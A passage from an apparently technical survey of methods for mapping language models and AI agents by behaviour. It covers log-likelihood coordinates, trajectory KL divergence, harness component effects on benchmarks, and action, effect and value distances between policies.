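| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 |
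| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

Most of the order is as expected. Fine-tuning typically changes a model less than half as much as switching to a random model of the same type. But individual changes vary widely around the medians. The mean for fine-tuning is 1.5, so some fine-tuned models end up very far from where they started.

Surprisingly, 8-bit quantisation moves a model about as far as fine-tuning does. It moved eight Llama 2 models in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. For models drawn at random from all families, the average was 0.67.

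The absolute values are harder to believe. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the texts contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte, based on the model that predicted them best. If 0.44 were the literal KL divergence for 8-bit quantisation, encoding a model's output with its quantised version would add more than half that many bits per byte, yet people use quantisation because it usually does little harm. The variance formula can produce 0.44 from a much smaller effect. The gap between the two models' scores only has to vary by about 35 bits from text to text, which is 5% of the 690 bits in a typical passage.

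CodeGemma's estimated KL divergence from its nearest neighbour is 1,655 nats per text, which is another reason to doubt the scale. In the data for 898 of the models, 98% of the log-likelihoods are above −1,496, so encoding a whole text rarely takes 1,655 nats, let alone 1,655 more with one model than with another. The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because KL divergence concerns texts that CodeGemma would write. Still, the estimate is probably much too high for models this far apart, and the scale is safer for ranking differences than for measuring message length.

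The ranking seems stable when the passages are replaced with others from the same source. With 10,000 new passages from the Pile, the distances between checkpoints of one Pythia model had a correlation of 0.99 with the original distances. Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of text.

They also compared how models moved on the map with how their weights changed. Late in training, the squared distance between a Pythia model's current and earlier weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On the map, the squared distance grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2, so doubling the steps increased it by only about 15%. The weights therefore kept drifting after the model's predictions had mostly settled. One likely reason is that many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

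### Prompts and responses

The probabilities a model gives to passages from the Pile reveal little about how it responds to a request. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) therefore measures the probability each model gives to a fixed response to each prompt. It maps 552 models with public weights, using 10,000 prompts and responses from Tulu 3, a public collection of examples for training assistants. Half the variance of d here approximates the KL divergence between two models' response distributions, averaged over the prompts.

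They tested the approximation more directly by having models generate responses and comparing the probabilities that each pair of models gave those responses. With eight models, the KL estimates from these probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those from the coordinates. With a more varied set of 24 models, the correlation fell to 0.83. It was 0.91 for pairs from the same family and 0.78 for pairs from different families, which fits the theory's assumption that the models are similar. These comparisons averaged the two directions of KL divergence and used coordinates calculated from the models' own responses. The main map used responses from Tulu 3, so these comparisons don't test how well it works.

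Centring is also more complicated with prompts. If the gap between two models is larger on some prompts than on others, subtracting one average per model doesn't remove that variation. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira prove that this variation has almost no effect on the distance between very similar models, but it can distort distances between less similar ones. Subtracting a separate average for each prompt would remove it, but this requires several responses per prompt, and their data had only one.

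The main benefit of including prompts is that the same model gets a new position when its prompt changes. The researchers tried adding "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, repeating every prompt twice, and doing both. They checked whether the displacement from doing both equalled the sum of the two separate displacements.

The median error was 6.2%, and the mean was 8.1%. Each error is a percentage of the distance from the model's final position to the average position of all the models with unchanged prompts, not of the length of the displacement. If models are much further apart than a prompt can move them, even a poor prediction will therefore have a small percentage error.

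Changes in the average log-likelihood of the responses give better evidence. Across models, the sum of the changes from each edit alone had a correlation of 0.987 with the change from both edits together. For scores on five benchmarks, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.92. Some of this agreement is automatic, because all the changes are measured from the same starting score. The evidence also covers only two simple edits, and the effects of two conflicting instructions might not add up.

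Predicting the size of an effect from the map was harder. The researchers fitted a formula that converted positions into benchmark scores, and used it to predict how much each prompt change would raise or lower a model's score. The correlation between predicted and actual score changes ranged from 0.25 to 0.73, depending on the benchmark and the prompt change. The same formula predicted the scores themselves much better, with correlations above 0.8 on four of the five benchmarks. It therefore reflects differences in ability between models better than the effect of a prompt on one model.

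### Access to probabilities

The method's main practical drawback is that many closed models don't return the probabilities it needs. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. OpenAI's main models returned them through GPT-5.4, the latest in the study.

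*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) examined OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 500 models. Only 23% of the reachable connections returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each point in the model's own output. The values also fluctuated when the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt repeatedly over two weeks.

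Even this partial access is usually not enough for a map. Scoring a text requires the probability of every token in it, however unlikely. One could send the model the text up to each token and ask for the next one, but a 250-token passage would take 250 requests, and the probability of any token outside the top 20 would still be missing.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) faced this problem in studying which parts of an agent's context affect its choices. It instead asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini whether the context supported a proposed action, and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. This method works with limited access, but it measures the model's judgement of an action rather than how likely the model is to take it.

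## Coordinates for agents that act over many steps

The maps described so far compare agents on inputs that don't depend on what the agents do. But when an agent works through a task step by step, its actions determine what it sees next. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, an agent might have to put a pillow in an armchair. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten kinds of command for such tasks, including going to an object, opening it and taking something from it. If one agent goes to the coffee table and another opens a cupboard, they get different descriptions of what is there, so they choose their next actions in different situations.

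A *trajectory* is the sequence of an agent's observations and actions on one task, and an action's *history* is the part of the trajectory before it. Two agents can respond in the same way to every recorded history researchers show them and still behave differently when they do a task themselves, because each would reach histories that the recordings don't contain.

### How small differences grow

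This problem is familiar from imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert. Suppose a driving program picks the wrong action once in 1,000 steps on the expert's own routes. If it stayed on those routes, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. But one mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, and the program may then get every later step wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, an error rate of ε on the expert's states can lead to T²ε expected mistakes over T steps, which is 10 in this example.

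*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the worst case isn't inevitable. Longer tasks need not require more training data if the program learns by maximising the log-probability of the expert's actions, the total reward has a fixed range, and the program uses the same policy at every step instead of learning a separate one for each. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks, relative to the expert. This is a reason to prefer log-probabilities over counting matching actions. But the result gives limited reassurance about maps, because nobody trained the agents on a map to copy the agent in the recordings.

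A similar build-up occurs in language models. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the version of a model that had written a set of training answers with the version being updated on them. The ratio of the probabilities the two versions gave each token stayed fairly stable along an answer. The ratio for all the text up to that point drifted increasingly far from one, because it is the product of the single-token ratios. If one version gives each token a probability 1% higher than the other does, it gives a run of 1,000 tokens a probability about 21,000 times higher.

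Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a recording stops applying to a different agent. Gonuguntla let one model start a coding task, stopped it partway, restored the files to their state at that point and gave another model the full history. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point. When the swap came 30% of the way through the task, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. In the controls, the first action differed in 35% of cases for one model and 6% for the other. After these early swaps, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference, compared with 34% to 39% after swaps at 70%.

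These numbers probably exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because Gonuguntla compared commands as exact text, which counts two ways of listing the same files as different. The two models were also small and solved at most 3% of the tasks. Still, most of a long recording may consist of situations another agent would not have reached.

### Trajectory KL

One way to compare what agents do when run is to compare their probability distributions over whole trajectories. The *trajectory KL* is the KL divergence between these distributions. The probability of a trajectory depends partly on how the environment responds, such as how a customer replies or whether a website loads. The probabilities of these responses are unknown, but they cancel, so the trajectory KL can be calculated without them.

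Suppose one agent asks a customer for an order number with probability 0.5, the customer supplies it with probability 0.8, and the agent then issues a refund with probability 0.6. This trajectory has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. For another agent, which asks with probability 0.1 and then refunds with probability 0.3, it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024. The ratio is 10, and it would be 10 whatever the customer's probability of replying, because that number appears in both products. In general, if π_i(a_t | h_t) is the probability that agent i takes action a_t after history h_t, then

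log [P_i(trajectory) / P_j(trajectory)] = Σ_t log [π_i(a_t | h_t) / π_j(a_t | h_t)].

The trajectory KL from agent i to agent j is the average of this sum over trajectories agent i produces. It also equals the KL divergence between the two agents' action probabilities at each step, summed over the steps and averaged over the histories agent i reaches. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to train an imitator, which requires asking the expert what it would do in the states the imitator visits.

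The measured difference between two agents depends on which histories are used to compare them. In the earlier example, one agent searches the files half the time and asks the user the other half, while a second searches nine times in ten. The KL divergence at that step is 0.51 nats from the first to the second and 0.37 nats in the other direction. If the agents behave identically after searching but differ by 2 nats in either direction after asking, the trajectory KL from the first to the second is 0.51 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.51 nats, because the first asks half the time. The second rarely asks, so its trajectory KL to the first is 0.37 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.57 nats. The 2-nat difference would not show up at all in recordings of an agent that never asks the user.

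Measuring trajectory KL directly means running every agent and having every other agent score its trajectories. For 100 agents, that is 9,900 ordered pairs of agents.

### Scoring agents on recorded work

Agent Behavior Maps, a method Fujikawa and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids most of this work by having all the agents score the same recordings. Adding an agent requires no new runs, whereas comparing agents by their tool use requires running each one.

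The researchers first collect a set of *reference trajectories*, which can come from any agent, including published logs of other people's experiments. They keep only the task, the observations and the actions from each trajectory. They leave out the original agent's plans, reasoning, summaries and standing instructions, which belong to that agent's harness.

At each recorded step, each agent's harness builds the model's input from this shared history. The paper's simplest harness, BASE, supplies the first observation and the last four steps. Another replaces older steps with a summary, and another has the model write a plan before acting. The same model can therefore receive different text at the same point in a recording, depending on its harness.

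Next, the model calculates the log-probability of the recorded action given that input. The recording then moves to its next step, regardless of what the agent would have done. The maps include only open-weight models because the method needs these log-probabilities. A model may give some probability to text that isn't a valid command, so in some experiments the researchers excluded such text and rescaled the remaining probabilities. They checked ten models both ways, and the choice typically moved a model by about 7% of the distance to its nearest neighbour.

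Finally, they centre the scores by subtracting each agent's average, as with fixed texts. The centred scores show which actions the agent assigns relatively high probability to in each situation.

### Step and trajectory coordinates

The scores can serve as coordinates in two ways. *Step coordinates* have one entry per recorded action, while *trajectory coordinates* have one entry per recording, equal to the sum of its action scores. In both cases, squared distance approximates KL divergence through the same variance formula as for texts. For step coordinates, the estimate of trajectory KL is half the average trajectory length times the average squared difference per step.

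Suppose we have two recordings of two steps each, and let d be the difference between two agents' log-probabilities for a recorded action. If d is +1 at both steps of the first recording and −1 at both steps of the second, the average squared difference is 1 and the step estimate is 1 nat. The trajectory version first adds the differences within each recording, which gives +2 and −2. The variance of these sums is 4, so the trajectory estimate is 2 nats. If d is instead +1 and then −1 in each recording, the step estimate is still 1 nat, but both sums are zero, so the trajectory estimate is zero.

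Trajectory coordinates thus depend heavily on whether the differences at separate steps have the same sign. When similar agents act for themselves, the terms that combine different steps nearly cancel, because the average of d over an agent's own choices at each step is close to zero whatever happened earlier. This average need not be close to zero in another agent's recordings. If one agent consistently prefers the actions in some recordings and the other agent prefers those in the rest, the trajectory estimate for 24-step tasks is 24 times the step estimate.

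### Four sources of error

Fujikawa and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate can be from the true trajectory KL. For step coordinates, with a chosen probability, the error is at most

T_max ε² (ε/4 + λ/2 + 3u) + μ²/(2T̄).

Here T_max is the greatest possible number of steps and T̄ the average number in recordings from the source. The other four symbols correspond to the four sources of error:

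- ε is the largest difference between the two agents' log-probabilities for any action. The variance formula is accurate only when this is small.
- λ measures the mismatch between the recordings and the trajectories that the agents would produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common.
- u reflects the limited number of recordings, and shrinks with the square root of that number.
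- μ is the average difference between the agents' total scores for a trajectory, which centring removes even though it may be a real difference.

More recordings reduce only u. Fixed texts don't have the mismatch error, which tends to grow with trajectory length. An agent that departs from a recorded route with probability 5% at each step has left it with probability 23% after five steps and 64% after twenty. Differences can also add up across more situations in a longer trajectory, which is why T_max multiplies the bound. For trajectory coordinates, the multiplier is T_max squared.

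Trajectory KL can also grow with the number of steps, so the error in the step version can grow without becoming a larger percentage of the KL. If all trajectories have the same length, the bound on the mismatch error is λ times the largest KL that ε permits. A λ of 0.1 would be tolerable, but open-ended tasks allow so many trajectories that two agents may rarely produce the same one, and λ could then be close to 1. The scores alone don't determine λ. The theorem therefore guarantees little for most pairs of different models, and the case for the maps depends on experiments.

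### Comparing the map with measured trajectory KL

In the most direct test, eight models each attempted 1,000 ALFWorld tasks. All eight completed runs on 988 of them, giving 7,904 trajectories with about 188,000 steps in total. Fujikawa and colleagues had every model score every trajectory and used the scores to calculate the trajectory KL for all 28 pairs of models, averaged over the two directions. They then compared the trajectory KL with distances on a map that used the pooled trajectories as its recordings.

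The rank correlation with the measured values was 0.95 for the step estimates and 0.94 for the trajectory estimates, so both put the pairs in nearly the right order. But the step estimates were too high by a median factor of 7.5, and the trajectory estimates by a factor of 74.

With 3,200 recordings instead of 100, the step estimates varied less from sample to sample, but the median overestimate was about 7.5 in both cases. The eight models also differed from one another far more than the near-identical agents that the theorem covers. The root-mean-square error of the step estimates was 2,056 nats, so at least one pair was off by at least that much. Trajectories averaged 24 steps, which makes the error more than 80 nats per step, and an error that large can't occur when two agents nearly agree on every action.

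The test that produced this impressive rank correlation favoured the map. The pool contained trajectories from every model, so the recordings covered what each of them does. The measured KL and the map distances also came from the same table of scores, so a model that gives the others' actions very low probabilities raises both. The 28 pairs come from only eight models, so they are not independent. A harder test used recordings from just two of the eight models, as one would when adding new agents to an existing map. The rank correlation fell to 0.88, which still suggests the order is mostly right. From then on, Fujikawa and colleagues use only the step version's distances, and only to rank pairs.

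### Predicting success without running the agent

The map of 100 models, all in the BASE harness, used recordings of 500 ALFWorld trajectories by Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 E4B, totalling 10,388 steps. The researchers then ran every model on 50 different ALFWorld tasks and on 50 tasks each from TextWorld (text adventure games), BFCL (calling software functions) and MiniWoB++ (small tasks on web pages). They predicted each model's success rate from the other 99 models' rates. One method averaged the rates of the nearest models on the map, and another fitted a weighted sum of the coordinates. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual success rates.

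| Test | Model size | Family average | Nearest on map | Weighted coordinates | Weighted coordinates and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| **TextWorld** | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| **BFCL** | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| **MiniWoB++** | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| **All four** | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

On ALFWorld, predictions from the nearest models had a typical error of 9 points, compared with 12.6 for predictions from model size. Some of this error must be chance, because each model tried each task only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the same 500 coding tasks, and an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With 50 tasks, scores would vary about three times as much if the tasks are otherwise similar. A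 map is therefore unlikely to predict such scores much more closely than within a few points.

The predictions were less useful outside ALFWorld. On TextWorld, the coordinates alone did not reliably reduce the error compared with predicting from model size. On MiniWoB++, predicting from the nearest models was worse than giving every model the same average score, and even the weighted coordinates were less accurate than size. Household recordings seem to carry some information about function calls, but not enough about web pages to replace a parameter count. Across all four tests, combining size with the coordinates worked better than using either alone.

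An agent's average log-probability for the recorded actions, which centring removes, predicted poorly, with a correlation of only 0.20 on ALFWorld. The useful information was therefore in the pattern of likely and unlikely actions. Some of the success could come from closely related models, since the 100 models include several versions of the same Llama and OLMo models. The weak results for family averages make this less of a concern, but an average over a large family can obscure the effect of one very closely related model.

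### Do neighbours act alike?

A map of behaviour should show more than which models succeed equally often, so Fujikawa and colleagues also compared the actions that models took in the same runs. For BFCL, they used half the tasks. They measured how often each type of action occurred, how many edits it took to turn one whole action sequence into another, which actions directly followed which, and whether the first actions matched.

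They measured how much more similar each model was to its five nearest neighbours than to the remaining models, in standard deviations of the differences between all pairs. For whole action sequences on ALFWorld, the advantage was 0.88 for neighbours on the map, 0.62 for members of the same family and 0.40 for models of similar size. It was 0.65 for models with the most similar success rates, but finding those rates requires running the models.

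The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for models' success rates and sizes. Strong models may act alike because they all find the shortest solution, and the adjustment helps account for this. On ALFWorld, map neighbours still had an advantage of 0.61 after the adjustment. It was 0.31 when the neighbours had to come from other families, so about half of the remaining advantage doesn't depend on having models from the same family nearby. The adjustment assumes that success rate and size have simple relationships with behaviour, so it can't rule out every effect of ability.

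Elsewhere the adjusted advantage for whole sequences was small, at 0.18 on TextWorld and 0.09 on both BFCL and MiniWoB++. It was larger, at 0.20 to 0.31, for which action directly follows another. That makes sense, because the coordinates come from judging one next action at a time. On TextWorld, after the adjustment, map neighbours were slightly less likely than other models to make the same first move.

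Map neighbours did not stand out for solving the same tasks. On ALFWorld, their advantage on this measure was 0.32, about the same as the 0.35 for members of the same family. The map would therefore be of little help in predicting whether a backup agent fails on the same tasks as the agent it replaces.

The similarity in actions also fades with distance. On ALFWorld, it is strongest for a model's nearest neighbour and falls to the average for all models at about the 30th nearest. Beyond that point, Fujikawa and colleagues have not shown that a larger distance means a larger difference in behaviour. They describe the map as a guide to which models are similar, "not by how much".

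Fujikawa and colleagues ran each model only once per task, so their data can't show how much a model's behaviour varies between runs. That variation may be large. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of one agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and go on to different solutions, even at temperature zero, and Fujikawa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. The differences they found between models were still fairly stable across tasks. Differences between whole sequences, measured on two random halves of the ALFWorld tasks, had a correlation of 0.91. But without repeated runs, we can't tell whether a model's nearest neighbour is almost as similar to it as a second run of the same model, or only more similar than most other models are.

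### Adding parts of a harness

The same coordinates can show how changing the harness affects an agent's behaviour. Scores are an awkward way to study this. Vats and Golev found that the harness changed the share of tasks solved by at most 8 percentage points, while token use differed 40-fold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tried seven models in three harnesses and found that switching harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same agent. Comparing harnesses on fixed recordings at least keeps the situations the same.

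Fujikawa and colleagues built 12 harnesses from three choices. A harness could show the model only recent steps, retrieve relevant older ones as well, or replace older ones with a summary. It could also include or omit a plan before acting, and include or omit written reasoning. BASE shows only recent steps and omits both planning and written reasoning. A component's displacement is the change in a model's position on the map when that component is added to BASE. If displacements add up, a model's scores in BASE and in the four harnesses with one added component are enough to predict its position in the other seven.

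The researchers tested this by scoring all 12 harnesses and comparing predicted with measured displacements. The main recordings came from airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench. The researchers also used ALFWorld and the coding test SWE-Bench. The table gives medians for adding two components. The cosine similarity compares the directions of the predicted and measured displacements. The relative error is the distance between the predicted and measured positions, divided by the length of the measured displacement.

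| | τ-bench | ALFWorld | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of models** | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| **Cosine similarity** | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| **Measured length / predicted length** | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| **Relative error** | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Predicting that the model would not move at all gives a relative error of 1. On ALFWorld, adding the displacements was barely better than this, although the general direction was right. With three components, the error was 1.25, which is worse than predicting no movement. On τ-bench, the sums were useful but still typically missed by almost half the length of the movement. Measuring error against the length of the movement is much stricter than measuring it against the distance from the centre of the map, which is how the 6.2% error for combined prompt changes on the earlier language model map was calculated.

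The result also depended on which components were combined. On τ-bench, retrieval and planning combined well, with a cosine of 0.97 and an error of 0.25. Planning and written reasoning combined worst, with a cosine of 0.81 and an error of 0.77, and together moved models only 74% as far as predicted. Perhaps the two serve much the same purpose, so adding the second has less effect when the first is already present.

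Some of the agreement is automatic. These harnesses skip retrieval and summaries when there are at most four earlier steps and the text is short. At those steps, retrieval plus planning is the same harness as planning alone, so the displacements add up apart from random variation in the plans. The τ-bench recordings average about 12 steps, so this could apply to a sizeable share of their steps. If one component moves a model much further than the other, the sum will also look accurate even if it gets the smaller effect wrong. The paper doesn't compare the sum with the larger displacement alone, which would show how much adding the smaller one improves the estimate.

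Studies of scores are similarly mixed. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require combining several facts. A formula that added up the components' effects explained 92% of the variation in scores, but much of that fit probably comes from tool use, because agents without tools scored close to zero. Smaller effects did not add up as well. Over ten repeats, an agent with tools scored 0.233. Adding only structured reasoning lowered this to 0.215, and adding only self-reflection lowered it to 0.193. The sum of these effects predicts 0.175 for an agent with both, but the actual score was 0.220. *AgentSpec* (2026), which studied agents in simulated physical environments, also attributes performance more to how components interact than to how strong each one is. Such interactions might partly explain why addition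 failed on ALFWorld.

Fujikawa and colleagues tested only harnesses of their own design, in which plans and reasoning disappear after each step. Many harnesses keep notes that influence later steps, and two components that write to the same notes could interact more. The recordings also hold the situations fixed, so the displacements don't capture how a component changes which situations the agent reaches. For example, a planner might lead an agent to open different files, which would change what a retrieval component can retrieve. The displacements may therefore not add up when the agent runs, even if they do on recordings.

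## What the distance between two agents measures

Whether two agents count as similar depends on whether we compare their actions, the effects of those actions, or how well the agents do. Two agents can take different actions that change the world in the same way, or change it in different ways and do equally well. The maps described so far mostly compare what agents say or do in a given situation. Researchers who train policies in simulated worlds have studied the other two comparisons more closely, because in simulation they can also measure what each action leads to and how much reward it earns.

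### Actions, effects and value

In the standard description of such a world, an agent with policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The world then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent collects a reward. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines three distances between policies. Each is the average, over a chosen distribution of states, of some measure D of how far apart two probability distributions are.

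- The *action distance* compares the probabilities of the actions, π(a | s).
- The *effect distance* compares the probabilities of the next state, P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).
- The *value distance* compares the distributions of the *return*, which is the total reward from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.

A two-by-two grid shows the difference. A robot starts in the bottom-left square and earns one point when it reaches the top-right square, which ends the game. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Suppose four robots are named after the move each always makes in the starting square: Up, Right, Left and Down. From either of the other two squares, they all move straight to the goal.

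For D we can use half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Any two of the robots take different actions in one square out of three, so averaging over the three squares gives these distances:

| Pair | Action distance | Effect distance | Value distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left and Down** | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
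| **Up and Right** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Up and Left** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Of the four robots, Left and Down push against different walls and never leave the starting square, while Up and Right reach the goal in two moves through different squares. A map of action distances places all four equally far apart, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A map of effect distances is a triangle, because Left and Down share a point. A map of value distances has only two points, one for the robots that reach the goal and one for those that don't.

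Language-model agents have the same ambiguity. Two different commands that list the same files are different actions with the same effect. A map of success rates would put GLM-5.2 in ZCode very close to GLM-5.2 in Inspect, although one tends to act too early and the other often fails to act.

The data kernel perspective space and Agent Behavior Maps both use versions of the action distance. Trajectory KL does too, even though it covers whole runs, because a trajectory includes the actions. It would put Left and Down infinitely far apart, since each gives zero probability to everything the other does in the starting square.

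### How the three distances are related

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the state, then policies with identical actions have identical effects, and policies with identical effects have identical value. The first part follows from the formula for P_π, which contains nothing about the agent except its action probabilities. For the second part, let V_π(s) be the average return from state s, R(s) the reward there, and γ a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Then

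V_π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) V_π(s′).

The policy enters this equation only through P_π, so two policies with the same effects have the same equation. That equation has only one solution, so the policies share it. They also have the same full distribution of returns, because they produce every sequence of states with the same probability.

The reverse doesn't hold, as the robots show, so going from actions to effects to value can only merge policies. Zhang and colleagues counted how many policies remain distinct in three small artificial worlds:

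| World | By action | By effect | By value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nchain** | 19,683 | 81 | 63 |
| **Upworld** | 19,683 | 8,748 | 161 |
| **Random** | 243 | 108 | 82 |

How much the choice of distance matters depends on the agents' environment. Comparing effects instead of actions shrinks the count 243-fold in Nchain but only about twofold in Upworld, where comparing value instead of effects shrinks it another 54-fold.

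The distance also depends on how predictable that world is. When Zhang and colleagues made a grid world more likely to replace the agent's chosen action with a random one, the action distance stayed the same, while the other two shrank. In the four-square grid, if this happens half the time, the effect distance between Up and Right falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

The second part of the theorem fails if the reward depends on the action itself. The equation then becomes

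V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)],

and the action probabilities affect the reward directly. Suppose that scraping the left wall costs a point and touching the bottom wall is free. Left and Down still have identical effects, but Left now loses a point on every move.

Zhang and colleagues think such cases are a minority. They argue that an action usually earns a reward because of the state it leads to, in which case the reward can be assigned to that state instead. This is hard to accept for agents whose actions cost money. Two searches can return the same page at different prices, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Even Zhang and colleagues' own experiments use Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose standard reward includes a penalty on its controls, according to *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini,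 Tenedini and colleagues, 2026). One remedy is to include the total spent so far in the state, so that spending more counts as a different effect.

The theorem also requires exact equality in every state, while a map tests only some states and shows approximate similarity. For example, two robots might both move up from the starting square, after which one steps right to the goal and the other pushes against the wall forever. If the starting square is the only probe, their action and effect distances are 0, but their value distance is 1. Small distances can also mislead, because an agent that deletes a customer's records one time in a thousand has an action distance of only 0.001 from one that never does.

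### Matching the states that agents visit

Work on compressing policies suggests that the choice of distance matters in practice. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress each policy's weights into a few numbers and expand them again, as Chang and colleagues did. But the new policy could have any weights, as long as it took nearly the same actions as the original in a sample of states. The compressed numbers are the policy's coordinates, and the action distance determines how the network arranges them.

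Tenedini and colleagues wanted to match how often each policy reaches each state and what it does there. Estimating this would have meant running a vast number of policies, so they used the difference in actions as a substitute that takes less computation. The substitute is justified because, over H steps, the KL divergence between the distributions of what two policies visit is at most H times the largest KL divergence between their action probabilities in any state.

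This bound is very loose for long tasks. Over 1,000 steps, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per action allows the distributions of states the policies visit to differ by up to 10 nats. The bound also depends on the largest difference in any state, whereas training reduced the average over sampled states. A policy could therefore match well on average and still go wrong in one crucial state.

Fraschini and colleagues compared policies by the states they visit, using the probability of being in each state, averaged over all the steps of a run. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a coarser measure related to the effect distance. It reflects where a policy goes over a whole run, while the effect distance covers only the next step.

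Fraschini and colleagues generated 50,000 policies with random weights and kept the most distinctive 5%. Their method favours policies that visit a wide range of states, or states that the other policies rarely reach, whereas the older method keeps policies whose actions are unusual. They then trained the compressing network and searched its coordinates for policies that did well on new tasks. They used four tasks in each of three simulations: Mountain Car (a car that must build up momentum to leave a valley), Reacher (a two-jointed arm) and Hopper.

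On Mountain Car and Reacher, matching actions and matching states gave similar results. On Hopper, the search collapsed when the coordinates came from matching actions, but with coordinates from matching states it was competitive with standard methods that don't use a compressed space. For hopping backwards, it found policies that scored higher than any in the training set. The difference is probably because a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so one slightly wrong movement can cut off the rest of the run.

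The comparison changes both which policies the network learns from and what it has to match, so Fraschini and colleagues tried all four combinations on Hopper. Matching states gave a smoother map, but the map contained few good policies when the older method chose the training set. Choosing policies by their visited states brought in good ones, but matching actions scattered them across the map. Only the two changes together produced clear regions of good policies. This is useful evidence, although it comes from looking at coloured maps made with two random seeds.

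The experiment shows that visited states are a better training signal for finding good policies, but not that the distance between two points on the resulting map measures how differently the policies at those points move. The new method pools the states that a group of policies visits and compares them with the pooled states that their reconstructions visit. Suppose one policy goes left and another goes right. If their reconstructions swap directions, the pooled states still match and the network incurs no error.

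The new method also has to run the policies. Fraschini and colleagues used 20 recorded runs of each policy in training, which is quick in a simulator but slow for an agent that spends an hour on a coding task. A language-model agent has no obvious list of states, so anyone mapping such agents would have to decide, for example, whether two customer records with the same balance but different notes are the same state.

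### When averages and text embeddings hide a difference

The data kernel perspective space has a more basic problem, because it averages an agent's answers to each question. Suppose we ask two agents to rate a refund request from 0 to 10. One always answers 5, and the other answers 0 half the time and 10 the other half. Both average 5, so if we use the ratings themselves as coordinates, the distance between the agents is 0, even though a customer would quickly notice that one is cautious and the other decides at random. Asking each agent more times only brings the measured distance closer to 0.

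How much information averaging loses depends on how many answers are possible. For a yes-or-no question, the average text embedding gives the exact frequency of "yes" if the two answers have different embeddings. A 768-dimensional average can determine the frequencies of at most 769 possible answers, and free text allows far more. Two agents can then give answers with different frequencies and still have exactly the same average embedding.

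The natural reply is to compare whole distributions. Zhang and colleagues do this with the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It needs a function k(x, y) that gives a high score to a pair of similar answers and a low score to a dissimilar pair. If x and x′ are separate answers from one agent, and y and y′ are separate answers from the other, then

D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

We take how similar each agent's answers are to one another and subtract how similar they are to the other agent's answers. If k is the product xy, D is the gap between the two agents' average answers, which is 0 for our pair. Zhang and colleagues use a bell-shaped function by default, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how quickly similarity falls as answers move apart. With σ = 5, the agent that always answers 5 and the one that alternates between extremes are about 0.60 apart, on a scale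 that can't exceed 1.41.

The distance also depends on the choice of width. With σ = 50, the same two agents are less than 0.01 apart, because 0, 5 and 10 all count as nearly the same answer.

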